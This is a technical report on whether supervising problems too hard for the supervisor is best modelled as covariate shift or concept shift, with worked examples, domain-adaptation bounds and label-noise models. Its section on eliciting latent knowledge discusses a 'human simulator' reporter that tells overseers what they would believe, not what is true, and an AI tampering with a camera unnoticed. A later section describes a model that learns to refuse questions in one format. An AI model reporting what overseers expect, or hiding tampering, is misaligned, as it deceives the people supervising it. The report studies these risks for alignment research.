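# Covariate Shift or Concept Shift: How to Model Supervision of Problems Too Hard for the Supervisor

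## Problems, true answers and the labels a supervisor gives

Supervised learning fits a model to problems that come with answers, and it works best when whoever supplied the answers knew them. Language model developers get many of these answers from people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, evaluators rate a model's outputs, and training reinforces the behavior they rate highly. The method becomes less reliable when evaluators cannot tell good outputs from bad ones. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) describes a future model that writes a million lines of complicated code. A person could not reliably judge whether such code follows the user's intentions or is safe to run, so some ratings would be wrong, and training would also reinforce behavior that was mistakenly rated highly.

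Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute expect the same problem when AI agents take over safety research and people check the results. Their paper, *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), calls a task hard to supervise when human judgement of the output is systematically flawed. It describes two ways to train a model for such tasks. Developers can train it on related tasks that are easier to judge and rely on generalization, or they can improve the judgements themselves (scalable oversight), for instance by breaking a task into parts that a person can check. Ansh, writing on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, makes a similar distinction but uses a different kind of generalization, in which a strong model learns from a weak teacher's imperfect labels on the hard tasks themselves and ends up better than the teacher.

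So relying on "generalization" can mean betting on good labels for easy problems or on bad labels for hard ones. Burns and colleagues give the statistical terms for both situations in an appendix. They call training on true labels for easy examples "a classic covariate shift problem" and say that their main experiments, in which a weak model supplies all the labels, are closer to concept shift and noisy labels. They add that it is unclear which setup is more relevant. Most work on supervising capable models, including that of Bowkis and colleagues and of Ansh, does not use these terms, so applying them to it is an interpretation. The terms are useful because statisticians have already worked out what a learner can and cannot achieve under each kind of shift.

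### Notation and a running example

Let X be a problem, Y its true label and S the label that the supervisor gives it, right or wrong. The supervisor is a person or a weaker model. The student is the model that learns from the labels, and it may be the more capable of the two. A labeling rule is the probability of each label given the problem. The truth has one such rule, P(Y | x), and the supervisor has another, P(S | x), where the bar reads "given" and the small x is a particular problem. Scott (2018), in *A Generalized Neyman-Pearson Criterion for Optimal Domain Adaptation*, works with the same three quantities: a feature vector, its true label, and the noisy label that a human annotator assigns to it. The supervisor's accuracy on a problem is

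a(x) = P(S = Y | x).

A small invented example illustrates the definitions. Every question is yes-or-no and has a certain answer, so P(Y = yes | x) is always 0 or 1. The supervisor can be asked the same question repeatedly, like a crowd of online workers, and each label is a new draw. Its accuracy depends on how difficult the question is.

| Difficulty | Share of questions | Accuracy of a fresh supervisor label | Accuracy of the supervisor's most frequent answer |
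|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50% | 98% | 100% |
| Medium | 40% | 80% | 100% |
| Hard | 10% | 40% | 0% |
| All | 100% | 85% | 90% |

The supervisor's overall accuracy is 0.5 × 0.98 + 0.4 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.85. Suppose a student sees enough labels to learn the supervisor's most frequent answer to each question. On easy and medium questions that answer is correct, so the student is always right. On hard questions the supervisor gives the wrong answer 60% of the time, so the student always gives it. The student's overall accuracy is 90%, five points higher than the supervisor's, but it gets every hard question wrong, while the supervisor gets 40% of them right.

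This student has learned the Bayes classifier of the supervisor's labeling rule. A Bayes classifier gives each problem its most probable label under a given rule; with two labels, it answers yes when the probability of yes is above one half. No classifier makes fewer errors on labels from that rule. The truth and the supervisor therefore each have a Bayes classifier, and in the example the two agree exactly where a(x) is above one half. Excess risk is a classifier's error rate minus the lowest error rate possible. Because the true answers are certain, the lowest possible error rate against them is zero, so the student's excess risk against the truth is 0.10, all from the hard questions.

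Work on weak supervisors usually reports a different number. Weak-to-strong generalization is the name that Burns and colleagues give to a student outperforming the weaker supervisor whose labels trained it, and their measure of it is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) ÷ (ceiling − supervisor's accuracy).

The ceiling is the accuracy that the same student reaches after training on true labels. A PGR of 1 means that the student does as well with weak labels as with true ones, and a PGR of 0 means that it does no better than its supervisor. In one of the smaller experiments, an old image classifier, AlexNet, labeled pictures with 56.6% accuracy. A stronger model trained on those labels reached 60.7%, against a ceiling of 63.7%, for a PGR of about 58%. An even stronger model reached 64.2%, against a ceiling of 74.9%. Its PGR was only 41.5%,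 despite its higher accuracy, because the gap between its supervisor's accuracy and its ceiling was larger.

PGR is an average, so it can hide large differences between easy and hard questions. If a student trained on true labels would answer everything correctly, the student in the running example has a PGR of (0.90 − 0.85) ÷ (1.00 − 0.85), or one third. Its PGR is 1 on both the easy and the medium questions. On the hard questions, it is (0 − 0.40) ÷ (1.00 − 0.40), or minus two thirds. A student can therefore have a respectable overall PGR and still do worse than its supervisor on the hard questions, which are the ones that motivated the exercise.

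The student's gain from 85% to 90% also depends on the supervisor's errors varying from one draw to the next, because it comes entirely from averaging away inconsistent mistakes. If the supervisor is instead a fixed model that gives a single answer to each question, a(x) is 0 or 1 for every question, and the 98%, 80% and 40% are shares of questions answered correctly. The most frequent answer is then the only answer, so a student that reproduces it is 85% accurate, the same as the supervisor.

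### Covariate shift, concept shift and posterior drift

Let L be the label attached to a problem. In training, L may be the true answer Y or the supervisor's label S. In use, L is always Y, because we want the true answer. Each shift is then a difference between the distribution in training and the distribution in use.

- Covariate shift: P_train(x) ≠ P_use(x), while P_train(L | x) = P_use(L | x). The problems change and the labeling rule does not.
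- Concept shift: P_train(L | x) ≠ P_use(L | x). The labeling rule changes, whether or not the problems do.

The difference is easy to see in linear regression, which *Generalization vs Specialization under Concept Shift* (Nguyen, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn, 2024) uses. Under covariate shift, the data points move along the same line and the regression coefficients stay the same, whereas under concept shift the coefficients differ between training and test.

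Authors define these terms differently. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) tried to standardize them in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*. In one of the definitions of covariate shift they collected, the labeling rule changes, whereas the term usually means that the rule stays the same. Their own definition of concept shift, for problems in which the features determine the label, is stricter than the one above because it also requires the distribution of problems to stay the same. González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, still found the terminology confusing a decade later. Their summary of common usage leaves open whether the problems change under concept shift, and this report adopts that looser definition.

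Researchers who study data streams use "concept drift" more broadly. *Analyzing concept drift and shift from sample data*, by Webb, Lee and colleagues, defines a concept as the whole joint distribution of problems and labels, so any change in that distribution is concept drift, including covariate shift. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (2026) separates "real" drift, which moves the decision boundary, from "virtual" drift, which changes only the inputs. It uses "expansionary virtual drift" for inputs from a region that the learner has never seen. If each problem's true answer is determined in the same way, a move from easy problems to hard ones would be virtual concept drift in the streaming vocabulary, but only covariate shift in the vocabulary used here.

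Statisticians call a change in the labeling rule "posterior drift", where "posterior" means the probability of a label given the problem. Papers on it usually restrict how much the two rules may differ, because otherwise the training labels need not carry any information about the truth. From here on, "concept shift" means any difference between the rules, and "posterior drift" means a model with such a restriction. The restrictions vary a great deal. In the descriptions that follow, t(x) is the true probability of yes for problem x, and s(x) is the probability that the supervisor says yes.

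Cai and Wei (2019), in *Transfer Learning for Nonparametric Classification*, assume that training and use share essentially the same problems, and that the two rules have the same Bayes classifier:

(s(x) − ½)(t(x) − ½) ≥ 0 for every x.

Their justification comes from crowdsourcing, where workers differ in accuracy but their answers "should be no worse than random guessing". The hard questions in the running example break this condition. When the true answer is yes, s(x) is 0.40 and t(x) is 1, so the product is −0.05.

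Scott also keeps the problems the same but instead requires that s(x) = φ(t(x)) for some strictly increasing function φ, so the annotator is more likely to say yes when the true answer is more likely to be yes. A supervisor can satisfy this condition while saying yes too readily on all problems, which makes their Bayes classifier wrong near the boundary, as long as they rank the problems correctly. The condition rules out the kind of difficulty in the example, where s(x) is 0.98, 0.80 and 0.40 for questions whose true answer is certainly yes. Those questions all have t(x) = 1, so they would need the same s(x). *A linear adjustment based approach to posterior drift in transfer learning* (Maity, Dutta and colleagues, 2021) lets the two decision boundaries differ, but requires the target rule to equal the source rule plus a weighted sum of a few known features of the problem, on the log-odds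 scale.

*Transfer Learning for Classification under Decision Rule Drift* (2025) sorts earlier work by whether the two Bayes classifiers coincide, which is the main dividing line in this literature and matters just as much for supervision. If they coincide, a student can get everything right by learning the supervisor's most frequent answer to each problem; otherwise, more labels of the same kind will only make the student more certain of the wrong answers.

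In work on weak supervisors, *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "posterior drift" for any difference in P(Y | x). The drift it studies is the difference between the strong model's rule before training and its rule after ideal training on the task. The weak supervisor's labels are a third quantity with their own errors, so the gap between S and Y is additional to this drift.

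### Three training designs

Suppose the student will face the running example's mix of 50% easy, 40% medium and 10% hard questions, and that success means giving the true answer. Developers can build the training set in several ways, and each differs from this target in a different way.

The most cautious design trains only on easy problems with true labels. The training problems follow P_use(x | easy) and the labels follow the true rule, so the training data differ from the target only in which problems they contain. Performance on hard problems after such training is called easy-to-hard generalization, which *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) describes as a fast-growing area with conflicting results. The shift from easy to hard problems is an extreme covariate shift, because the hard problems lie outside the support of the training distribution, which is the set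 of problems it can produce. Maity and colleagues exclude such cases by assumption, since the labeling rule cannot be estimated from source data at a point where there are none. The true rule does stay the same from easy to hard problems, but the training data cannot show this, so any guarantee has to rely on something beyond them.

In practice, someone has to label the easy problems too, and in the running example the supervisor labels them correctly 98% of the time. A practical version of this design therefore includes a small amount of concept shift. This does little harm, because the supervisor's most frequent answer to every easy question is still the true one.

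In a second design, the training set has the same mix of easy and hard problems as the target, and the supervisor labels all of it. Now P_train(x) = P_use(x), but the labels follow P(S | x) instead of P(Y | x). This is concept shift even in the strict sense of Moreno-Torres and colleagues. It is also the main setup of Burns and colleagues, who train a small model on true labels, use it as the supervisor to label held-out examples, and train a large model on those labels. They then train another copy of the large model on true labels to find the ceiling on its performance. They note that the supervisor's errors depend on the individual example, which makes them much harder to deal with than uniform noise, and that one natural pattern is for the supervisor to do well on easy examples and poorly on hard ones.

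In a variant of this setup, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) trains the weak supervisor on one distribution of inputs and has it label another, so the problems also shift, but before the student is trained. The student usually makes less use of its capabilities than it does without the shift. For the student, this is still mainly concept shift, because the unfamiliar inputs affect it by lowering a(x).

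The remaining design puts supervisor labels through a reliability filter, a procedure that keeps only the labels judged likely to be correct. Ansh credits Roger Grosse with the suggestion that a labeler might label only the points on which they are very confident, and Burns and colleagues tried keeping the 5% to 20% of examples in each class on which the weak model was most confident. Let K = 1 mean that the filter keeps an example. The training distribution then has two parts:

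P_train(x) = P(K = 1 | x) P_use(x) ÷ P(K = 1), and P_train(L | x) = P(S | x, K = 1).

The kind of shift that can result depends on what determines K. Moreno-Torres and colleagues distinguish selection that depends on the problem alone, which can produce only covariate shift, from selection that also depends on the label, which can change the labeling rule as well. They study the selection of correctly labeled data, where a changed rule is a defect, but such a change may be desirable when the labels come from a supervisor.

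Real filters fall between two extremes. A filter that discards every hard question, whatever label the supervisor gave it, keeps 90% of the examples, and 90% of the remaining labels are right (0.81 ÷ 0.90). It leaves the supervisor's rule unchanged but removes hard questions from the support of the training distribution. A filter that discards every wrong label would keep 85% of the examples, all correctly labeled. Hard questions would make up just under 5% of the training set instead of 10%, and with enough data the student could learn the truth everywhere. This filter would turn concept shift into mild covariate shift, but building it would require already knowing the answers to the hard questions.

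| Design | Training problems | Training labels | What differs from the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels on easy problems | Easy only | True rule | Problems only (covariate shift, hard problems outside the support) |
| Supervisor labels on hard problems | Same mix as in use | Supervisor's rule | Labels only (concept shift) |
| Supervisor labels that pass a filter | Whatever the filter keeps | Supervisor's rule among kept labels | Problems, and also labels unless the filter removes every error |

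The last row is formally the worst case, because problems and labels can both differ from the target. Even so, Scott obtained optimal classification, by one particular criterion, with both changes present. The result requires the increasing function φ and a training support that contains the support in use. Moreno-Torres and colleagues had written of such double shifts in 2012 that "we currently consider them impossible to solve", which was too pessimistic as a general verdict.

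### When the supervisor's rule stays the same

Concept shift, as defined above, is a difference between the labels in training and the true answers in use. It can occur even if the supervisor follows the same rule on easy and hard problems.

Consider a supervisor who accepts a mathematical proof whenever each line seems to follow from the one before. This rule nearly always gives the right verdict on short textbook proofs. On long proofs it lets through any error that is plausible enough, and Bowkis and colleagues list compelling but false proofs among the mistakes that current models make. The supervisor applies the same rule to every proof, so P(S | x) is a single function over all of them, as is P(Y | x). The agreement between the two, a(x), falls as the proofs get harder. The figures of 98%, 80% and 40% in the running example are three values of that agreement, and they are consistent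 with a supervisor whose rule never changes.

A supervisor who simply didn't know the answers to hard yes-or-no questions would guess, and would be right about half the time. For accuracy to fall below one half, the supervisor's habit has to lead to wrong answers more often than right ones. Bowkis and colleagues give a reason to expect this after training on human approval: the remaining errors in a model's work are concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch.

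If the true rule and the supervisor's rule are both fixed, moving from easy to hard questions is a covariate shift under either one. A student that sees only easy questions with the supervisor's labels has data that fit both rules almost equally well, but the rules give different answers on hard questions. The labels alone do not determine which rule the student will apply to hard questions. That also depends on what the student already knew and which rule is simpler for it to represent.

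A supervisor's rule can also change. *Learning Stable Predictors from Weak Supervision under Distribution Shift* (2026) defines supervision drift as a difference between two contexts in the probability of a weak label given the same input. This would happen if raters received new instructions halfway through a project, or if they hurried through the hard batch because it came last. Including the same questions in the easy and hard batches can, in principle, distinguish drift from a fixed rule with declining accuracy. If the supervisor answers those questions in the same proportions in both batches, the rule has not changed, and the loss of accuracy on the hard batch is due to the problems.

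## The case for a fixed labeling rule

A long proof is valid or invalid whether or not the supervisor can follow it. More generally, if a question has a factual answer, the true rule P(Y | x) does not depend on who can check that answer. If a supervisor labels only the problems they can judge, easy problems are overrepresented in the training data, but the labels are correct and follow the same rule that the student will need on hard problems. Labeling every problem provides more data, but some of the labels will be wrong. On the covariate-shift view, it is therefore better to leave the problems that the supervisor cannot judge unlabeled.

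The argument suits some tasks better than others. In the lecture slides *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David (2012) calls an unchanged labeling rule a reasonable assumption for tagging parts of speech but warns that it may fail for other tasks. The rule for what counts as a noun is the same in a newspaper and a medical report. But whether an essay is good depends partly on the reader, so there may be no single rule that extends from the essays a supervisor can judge to the ones they can't. The supervisor also has to recognize which problems they can judge, which is a difficulty for reliability filters too.

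### Importance weighting

Even with correct labels, a training set full of easy problems gives a distorted picture of how well a student will do in use. Importance weighting corrects the distortion by counting some training examples more heavily than others. Let ℓ(h(x), y) be the loss when the student h answers problem x and the true label is y, for example 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The student's average loss in use is

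R_use(h) = Σ_x P_use(x) Σ_y P_use(y | x) ℓ(h(x), y).

If the labeling rule is the same in training, P_train(y | x) can replace P_use(y | x). Multiplying and dividing by P_train(x) then gives

R_use(h) = Σ_x P_train(x) w(x) Σ_y P_train(y | x) ℓ(h(x), y) = E_train[w(X) ℓ(h(X), L)], where w(x) = P_use(x) ÷ P_train(x)

and L is the training label. So a weighted average over the training data estimates the loss in use without any labels from there. The replacement is valid only if the two rules are the same. The division is valid only if the training support contains the support in use, so that P_train(x) is never zero for a problem the student will face. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) points out that the second condition typically fails in the high-dimensional problems of modern machine learning. Developers also need to know the weights. They can estimate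 them from unlabeled problems, but Ben-David notes that learning the ratio problem by problem may take unrealistically large samples.

Suppose developers have 10,000 true labels, mostly for easy problems, and the student will face mostly hard ones. This is a harder mix than in the original running example. Within each level of difficulty, the problems in training and in use are alike, so every problem at that level has the same weight.

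| Difficulty | Share in training | Share in use | Weight | Number of labels | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80% | 10% | 0.125 | 8,000 | 10% |
| Medium | 18% | 30% | 1.67 | 1,800 | 30% |
| Hard | 2% | 60% | 30 | 200 | 60% |

The weighted average has the right expected value, but 200 labels carry 60% of the weight, so it varies a lot from one sample to another. Statisticians express this cost as an effective sample size: the number of labels drawn directly from the distribution in use that would give an equally precise estimate. The usual approximation is

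N ÷ E_train[w(X)²] = 10,000 ÷ (0.80 × 0.125² + 0.18 × 1.67² + 0.02 × 30²) ≈ 540.

The hard problems contribute 18 of the 18.5 in the denominator. The 10,000 labels are therefore worth about 540.

This figure is only a rough guide. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) traces the formula to a 1992 technical report and criticizes the approximations behind it. One flaw is that the formula uses only the weights, although precision also depends on the quantity being estimated. If a student gets a fifth of the hard problems wrong and everything else right, the standard large-sample variance implies that the 10,000 labels are worth only about 350 labels from use for estimating its error rate. If it gets a fifth of the easy problems wrong and everything else right, they are worth about 20,000, because the training set contains eight times as many easy problems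 as a sample of the same size from use would.

The effective sample size falls steeply as hard problems become rarer in training. If they make up 0.1% of the training set instead of 2%, with easy problems taking their place, it falls to about 28. If the training set contains no hard problems, their weight is 0.60 ÷ 0, which is undefined, and no reweighting of the other problems can estimate performance on them.

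### When weights are unnecessary

Even when training and use differ a great deal, weighting is unnecessary if the model is well-specified, meaning that some setting of its parameters reproduces the true rule exactly. In that case, ordinary maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameters that make the training labels most probable, does better without weights. When the model is misspecified, Shimodaira (2000) found in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* that the ratio w(x) is the best choice of weight in large samples.

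Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, gives a short explanation. Let θ* be the setting that reproduces the true rule. For any other setting θ and any problem x,

E[log p_θ*(Y | x)] − E[log p_θ(Y | x)] = KL(p_θ*(· | x) ‖ p_θ(· | x)) ≥ 0,

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. So θ* is at least as good as θ on every single problem. It therefore has the lowest expected loss under any mix of problems, and changing the mix with weights only adds variance. A misspecified model has to compromise. If a straight line approximates a curve, it can be accurate at one end or the other but not everywhere, and the weights determine where it should be accurate.

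Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, extended this result to finite samples. Under regularity conditions, they proved that the excess loss of unweighted maximum likelihood in use is at most about

Tr(I_use I_train⁻¹) ÷ n,

where n is the number of labels. The matrices I_use and I_train are the Fisher information in use and in training, which measures how much a labeled problem reveals about each parameter. No algorithm can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor in the worst case. The theorem places no limit on w(x), so what matters is whether the training problems reveal the parameters that matter in use. Easy problems alone can be enough if the form of the rule is known: points at one end of a straight line determine the whole line.

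Ge and colleagues argue that the well-specified case is increasingly relevant because large models are expressive enough to come close to containing the true rule. But expressiveness also makes the parameters harder to determine from easy problems, which weakens this defense of easy labels. A model flexible enough to represent the true rule can usually also represent many rules that agree with it on easy problems and differ on hard ones. If the training problems do not distinguish these rules, I_train has no inverse and the bound is no longer finite.

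### What the error bounds guarantee

Another guarantee uses only the rarity of problems in training. Ben-David defines the weight ratio C as the smallest value of P_train(x) ÷ P_use(x) over all problems that can occur in use. If the labeling rule is the same,

error in use ≤ error in training ÷ C.

In the example above, C is 0.02 ÷ 0.60, or one thirtieth, so a student with a 1% error rate on the training distribution could have an error rate as high as 30% in use. Hard problems make up 2% of the training distribution and 60% of the problems in use, so if all the student's errors are on hard problems, it gets half of them wrong and its error rate in use is 30%. A student that can drive its training error to nearly zero will succeed in use without any weights. If the labels are uncertain, or no available classifier fits them well, the training error cannot fall below some level above zero,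 and the bound may be worthless.

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, derived a bound that does not require the same labeling rule. Let H be the set of classifiers that the learner can choose from. Apart from a term for sampling error, every h in H satisfies

ε_use(h) ≤ ε_train(h) + D + λ.

Here ε_train(h) and ε_use(h) are the error rates of h against the labels in training and in use. D measures how much the problems differ between training and use. It is the largest difference, over all pairs of classifiers in H, between how often the two disagree in training and how often they disagree in use. The joint error, λ, is the smallest value of ε_train(h) + ε_use(h) that a single classifier in H can achieve.

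The proof compares h with the classifier h* that achieves λ. In use, the error of h is at most the error of h* plus the rate at which the two disagree. That rate is at most D higher in use than in training. In training, the two disagree only when at least one of them is wrong, so the rate is at most ε_train(h) + ε_train(h*). Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

Developers can estimate D from unlabeled problems, but estimating λ takes true labels for the problems met in use, which developers lack. λ can also be large for two different reasons. The labeling rules may differ, or the rule may be the same but no classifier in H is flexible enough to fit both distributions. Ben-David and colleagues also gave a cruder bound with a separate term for the difference between the rules, but their main bound includes that difference in λ.

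λ is also insensitive to whether the supervisor's errors average out. Take the original running example and let the supervisor label the same mix of problems that the student will face, so D is zero. If H contains the truth, λ is 0.15, the supervisor's error rate. It is 0.15 whether each label is a fresh draw or the supervisor's answers are fixed, although only fresh draws let a student beat the supervisor by learning the most frequent answers.

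An unchanged rule does not make λ unnecessary, as Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) showed in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*. Their example uses points spaced evenly along a line, with labels alternating between 0 and 1. The training problems are the points labeled 0, and the problems in use are the points labeled 1. The learner can choose only a cutoff, answering 1 below it and 0 above. A cutoff that fits the training data perfectly gets nearly every problem in use wrong. λ is close to 1 even though each point has one fixed label and D is tiny, because any interval contains almost the same share of the training problems as of the problems in use.

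The example exposes a weakness in the argument that truth does not depend on who checks it. If no problem occurs in both training and use, any labels are compatible with a single unchanged rule. The same is nearly true when there are far more possible problems than sampled ones, as there are for questions written in ordinary language. Assuming an unchanged rule is informative only with a further assumption about how the answers to different problems are related. The same paper proved that, without labels from use, an unchanged rule does not guarantee success if only one of D and λ is small.

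Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, obtained a negative result under conditions that look even more favorable. The rule is the same, and no problem is more than twice as common in use as in training. The learner also knows a very simple set of classifiers, with VC dimension 1 (VC dimension is a standard measure of a set's complexity), that includes a perfect classifier for the problems in use. Even so, for any finite number |X| of possible problems, there is such a set for which no algorithm can guarantee an error rate of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ if the total number of examples is below

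√((1 − 2(ε + δ)) |X|).

The total includes labeled training problems and unlabeled problems from use. With a trillion possible problems and ε = δ = 0.1, the total must be at least about 775,000, and this minimum grows without limit as the number of possible problems grows. In ordinary learning, the number of examples needed for a set this simple would not depend on the number of possible problems.

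This is a worst-case result. It assumes the learner knows a set of classifiers that contains a perfect one for the distribution where it will be used, but need not contain one that fits the training distribution. Ben-David explains that if the learner instead knows a simple set with a perfect classifier for the training distribution, ordinary training is enough, because a near-zero training error keeps the error in use low as long as C is above zero. Even in the worst case, most of the examples can be unlabeled, so collecting hard problems is useful before anyone can answer them. These positive results don't cover training on easy problems alone, because C is then zero.

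### Truth and the human simulator

The main objection to relying on easy labels is that they fit the supervisor's rule and the true rule equally well, so a student may learn to predict the supervisor instead of reporting the truth.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with an imaginary AI system that protects a diamond. One part, the predictor, forecasts what a camera will show if the system carries out a given plan. The developers train a second part, the reporter, to use the predictor's internal information to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They can't train the reporter on sophisticated plans, because a thief might have replaced the diamond with a fake or tampered with the camera without their noticing. So they train it on simple situations in which people can tell what happened, and hope it will also answer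 honestly when people can't tell.

Two kinds of reporter would do equally well in training. A "direct translator" converts the predictor's information about the diamond into an answer. A "human simulator" predicts what a person would conclude from the actions and the video. Their answers match whenever people understand the situation, but differ when the predictor has information about tampering that a person would miss.

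In the original running example, a student that reports the truth scores 100% overall and a simulator scores 90%. They answer every easy and medium question identically, so no number of labels for those questions can distinguish them. On the harder mix in the importance-weighting example, the simulator's score falls to 40%. If training uses only easy problems, the two students never disagree in training but disagree on 60% of problems in use. D is therefore at least 0.60 for any set of classifiers that includes both students, and the bound of Ben-David and colleagues cannot guarantee an error rate below 60%, even for a student that makes no errors in training.

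When two students otherwise fit the labels equally well, labeling mistakes can favor the wrong one. Christiano and colleagues note that if people make mistakes in the training data, the human simulator fits those labels better because it copies the mistakes. This is a danger when the supervisor repeatedly gets the same easy questions wrong. If the errors on 2% of easy questions are independent, as in the running example, neither student can predict which labels will be wrong.

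True labels for a few hard problems would be enough to rule out the simulator. Of the 10,000 labels in the weighting example, 200 are for hard problems, and the simulator would get all 200 wrong. But if the supervisor provides those 200 labels, about 120 will be false, and the set will favor the simulator. Without weights, the simulator matches the supervisor's labels only 0.4 percentage points more often than the truth does. Weighting the hard labels by 30 increases this advantage to 12 points. The weights are appropriate when only the mix of problems changes, but here they magnify the difference between the supervisor's labeling rule and the true one.

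Developers can sometimes obtain true labels by creating problems whose answers they know. Christiano and colleagues consider having a person operate the vault, try to fool other people who are watching, and then label what happened. A reporter that predicts what the onlookers would say would fail on this data, but one that reasons like a better-informed person, checking every trick a human operator could have thought of, would still pass. The latter would go wrong later, when the AI system tampers in a way that depends on physics no person understands. The new labels extend the training support, but some problems remain outside it.

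### Whether pretraining favors the truth

But a student starts with existing knowledge, which may favor honest reporting. Christiano and colleagues themselves call it "prima facie plausible" that training on easy questions would produce an honest reporter. The predictor already needs to understand the situation to make its forecasts, and putting that understanding into words may be the most natural way to answer questions. A reporter that simulated human answers would also need a model of how people reason and where they go wrong. If pretraining has already taught a language model what makes a proof valid, a few easy examples may be enough to teach it to report validity on both short and long proofs.

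In this form, the argument no longer rests on the labels alone. *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Dong, Liu and Mao, 2025) provides a way to state what else it depends on. The paper assumes that the labeling rule is drawn from a known probability distribution. With unlimited training data, the learner knows the rule perfectly on the training support, but many classifiers may still match it there. The best learner gives each new problem the label with the highest total probability among those classifiers.

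Suppose that only two candidate rules remain in the running example: the truth as described, which gives the correct labels in use with probability p, and the supervisor's usual answers, which give them otherwise. The rules differ on 10% of the questions, so the best learner's expected error rate is 0.10 × min(p, 1 − p), or 3% if p is 0.7. More easy labels leave p unchanged because both rules fit them equally well. For supervision, we already know which rule we want, so in practice the result depends on whether the student's starting preferences favor it. Pretraining can help by setting those preferences, but we cannot confirm from the easy labels that it has.

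The truth may not always be the simpler rule. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses cases where the human simulator is much simpler and faster than the direct translator. One proposed remedy would reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal information. But a simulator could earn that reward without becoming more honest, by using the information as a random seed to choose among the situations a person would consider possible. Pretraining on human writing also gives a language model extensive practice in predicting what people would say, including their mistakes, so it may make both rules easier to learn.

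A recent mathematical model shows how an initial preference could grow during training. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, treat a language model as a mixture of fixed policies, or ways of responding, and let reinforcement learning change only their weights. Let w_i be the weight of policy i, r* the highest average reward that any policy earns on the training tasks, and R the mixture's current average reward. For two policies i and j that both earn r*, their gradient equations imply

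d/dt log(w_i ÷ w_j) = (w_i − w_j)(r* − R).

As long as worse policies still have some weight, R is below r*, and whichever of the two began with more weight increases its lead in weight. If reporting the truth and predicting the supervisor earn equal rewards on easy problems, training would therefore strengthen whichever one pretraining had favored. That supports the reply if pretraining favors the truth and counts against it otherwise. Real training can also change the policies themselves, so experiments with easy training data are needed to find out what students do.

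Difficulty may not be the only thing that changes between training and deployment. Bowkis and colleagues point out that good performance on hard tasks must also survive that move, and Barzdukas and colleagues built a small example of how it might fail to. They trained a language model to respond as either "Alice", who answered multiple-choice questions marked A and refused the same questions marked B, or "Bob", who did the reverse. Reinforcement learning on questions marked A then raised accuracy on them from 40% to 63%, while accuracy on those marked B fell from 40% to zero. Because the researchers built the refusals into the model, the experiment does not show how often this happens naturally. Alice also earned more reward in training than Bob, so the experiment did not test which behavior training favors when two earn equal reward. It shows that a model can improve on its training problems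 and stop answering the same problems elsewhere, even though the correct answers are unchanged.

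## The case for treating supervisor errors as noise around the truth

Many rules that agree on easy problems differ on hard ones. Labels for hard problems can help a student choose between those rules, even if many of the labels are wrong. If a supervisor is right more often than wrong on every problem, the errors behave like noise, and a student that sees enough labels can average them away and learn the truth even where no single label is reliable.

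In the simplest version, the supervisor gives the wrong answer to every yes-or-no problem with the same probability ν, which is below one half. A student with a true error rate of e then disagrees with the supervisor's labels at a rate of

e(1 − ν) + (1 − e)ν = ν + (1 − 2ν)e.

This disagreement rate rises with the student's error rate e, so the student that fits the noisy labels best is also the most accurate. If the flip rate ν is 0.15, a perfect student disagrees with 15% of the labels, and a student that is wrong 10% of the time disagrees with 22%. According to *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026), ordinary training still works when labels flip at random because the flips preserve the expected ordering of the candidate classifiers.

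The supervisor in the running example is also wrong 15% of the time, but its errors are concentrated on hard questions. A student that reports the truth disagrees with 15% of fresh labels, while one that gives the supervisor's most frequent answer to each question disagrees with 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 13%, so the second student fits the labels better.

Errors that depend on the problem are common. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) gives the example of blurry X-rays, which doctors mislabel more often than clear ones. It allows such errors as long as, for every problem, the probabilities of mislabeling a true yes and a true no add up to less than one. The label is then still informative, but the supervisor's most frequent answer may be wrong. Suppose reviewers flag 40% of faulty programs and 5% of sound ones. Their error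 rates of 60% and 5% add up to less than one, but their most frequent verdict on a faulty program is that it is sound.

### Supervisors who rank problems correctly

A student that learned those reviewers' most frequent verdict would never flag anything. But their labels contain more information than that. If t(x) is the probability that program x is faulty, the probability that a reviewer flags it is

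s(x) = 0.05 + 0.35 t(x).

The probability that reviewers flag a program rises with t(x), the probability that it is faulty, so ranking programs by either probability gives the same order. Scott's model covers any supervisor for whom s(x) = φ(t(x)), where φ is strictly increasing, and it allows the mix of problems to change at the same time.

Scott's criterion selects the classifier that finds the most true positives while marking at most a fixed share of problems, which suits an audit team that can inspect only that share of programs. The best classifier marks every problem for which t(x) is above some cutoff. Because φ preserves order, those problems also have the highest values of s(x). A student can therefore estimate s(x) from the supervisor's labels, rank unlabeled problems from use by that estimate, and lower the cutoff until it has marked the permitted share, all without any true labels.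 Scott calls the criterion "immune" to the shift, meaning that the optimal classifier is the same for the supervisor's labels as for the truth. He cites a similar result for the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen true yes ranks above a randomly chosen true no. The ordinary error rate is not immune here, since φ can move the point at which yes becomes the more probable label.

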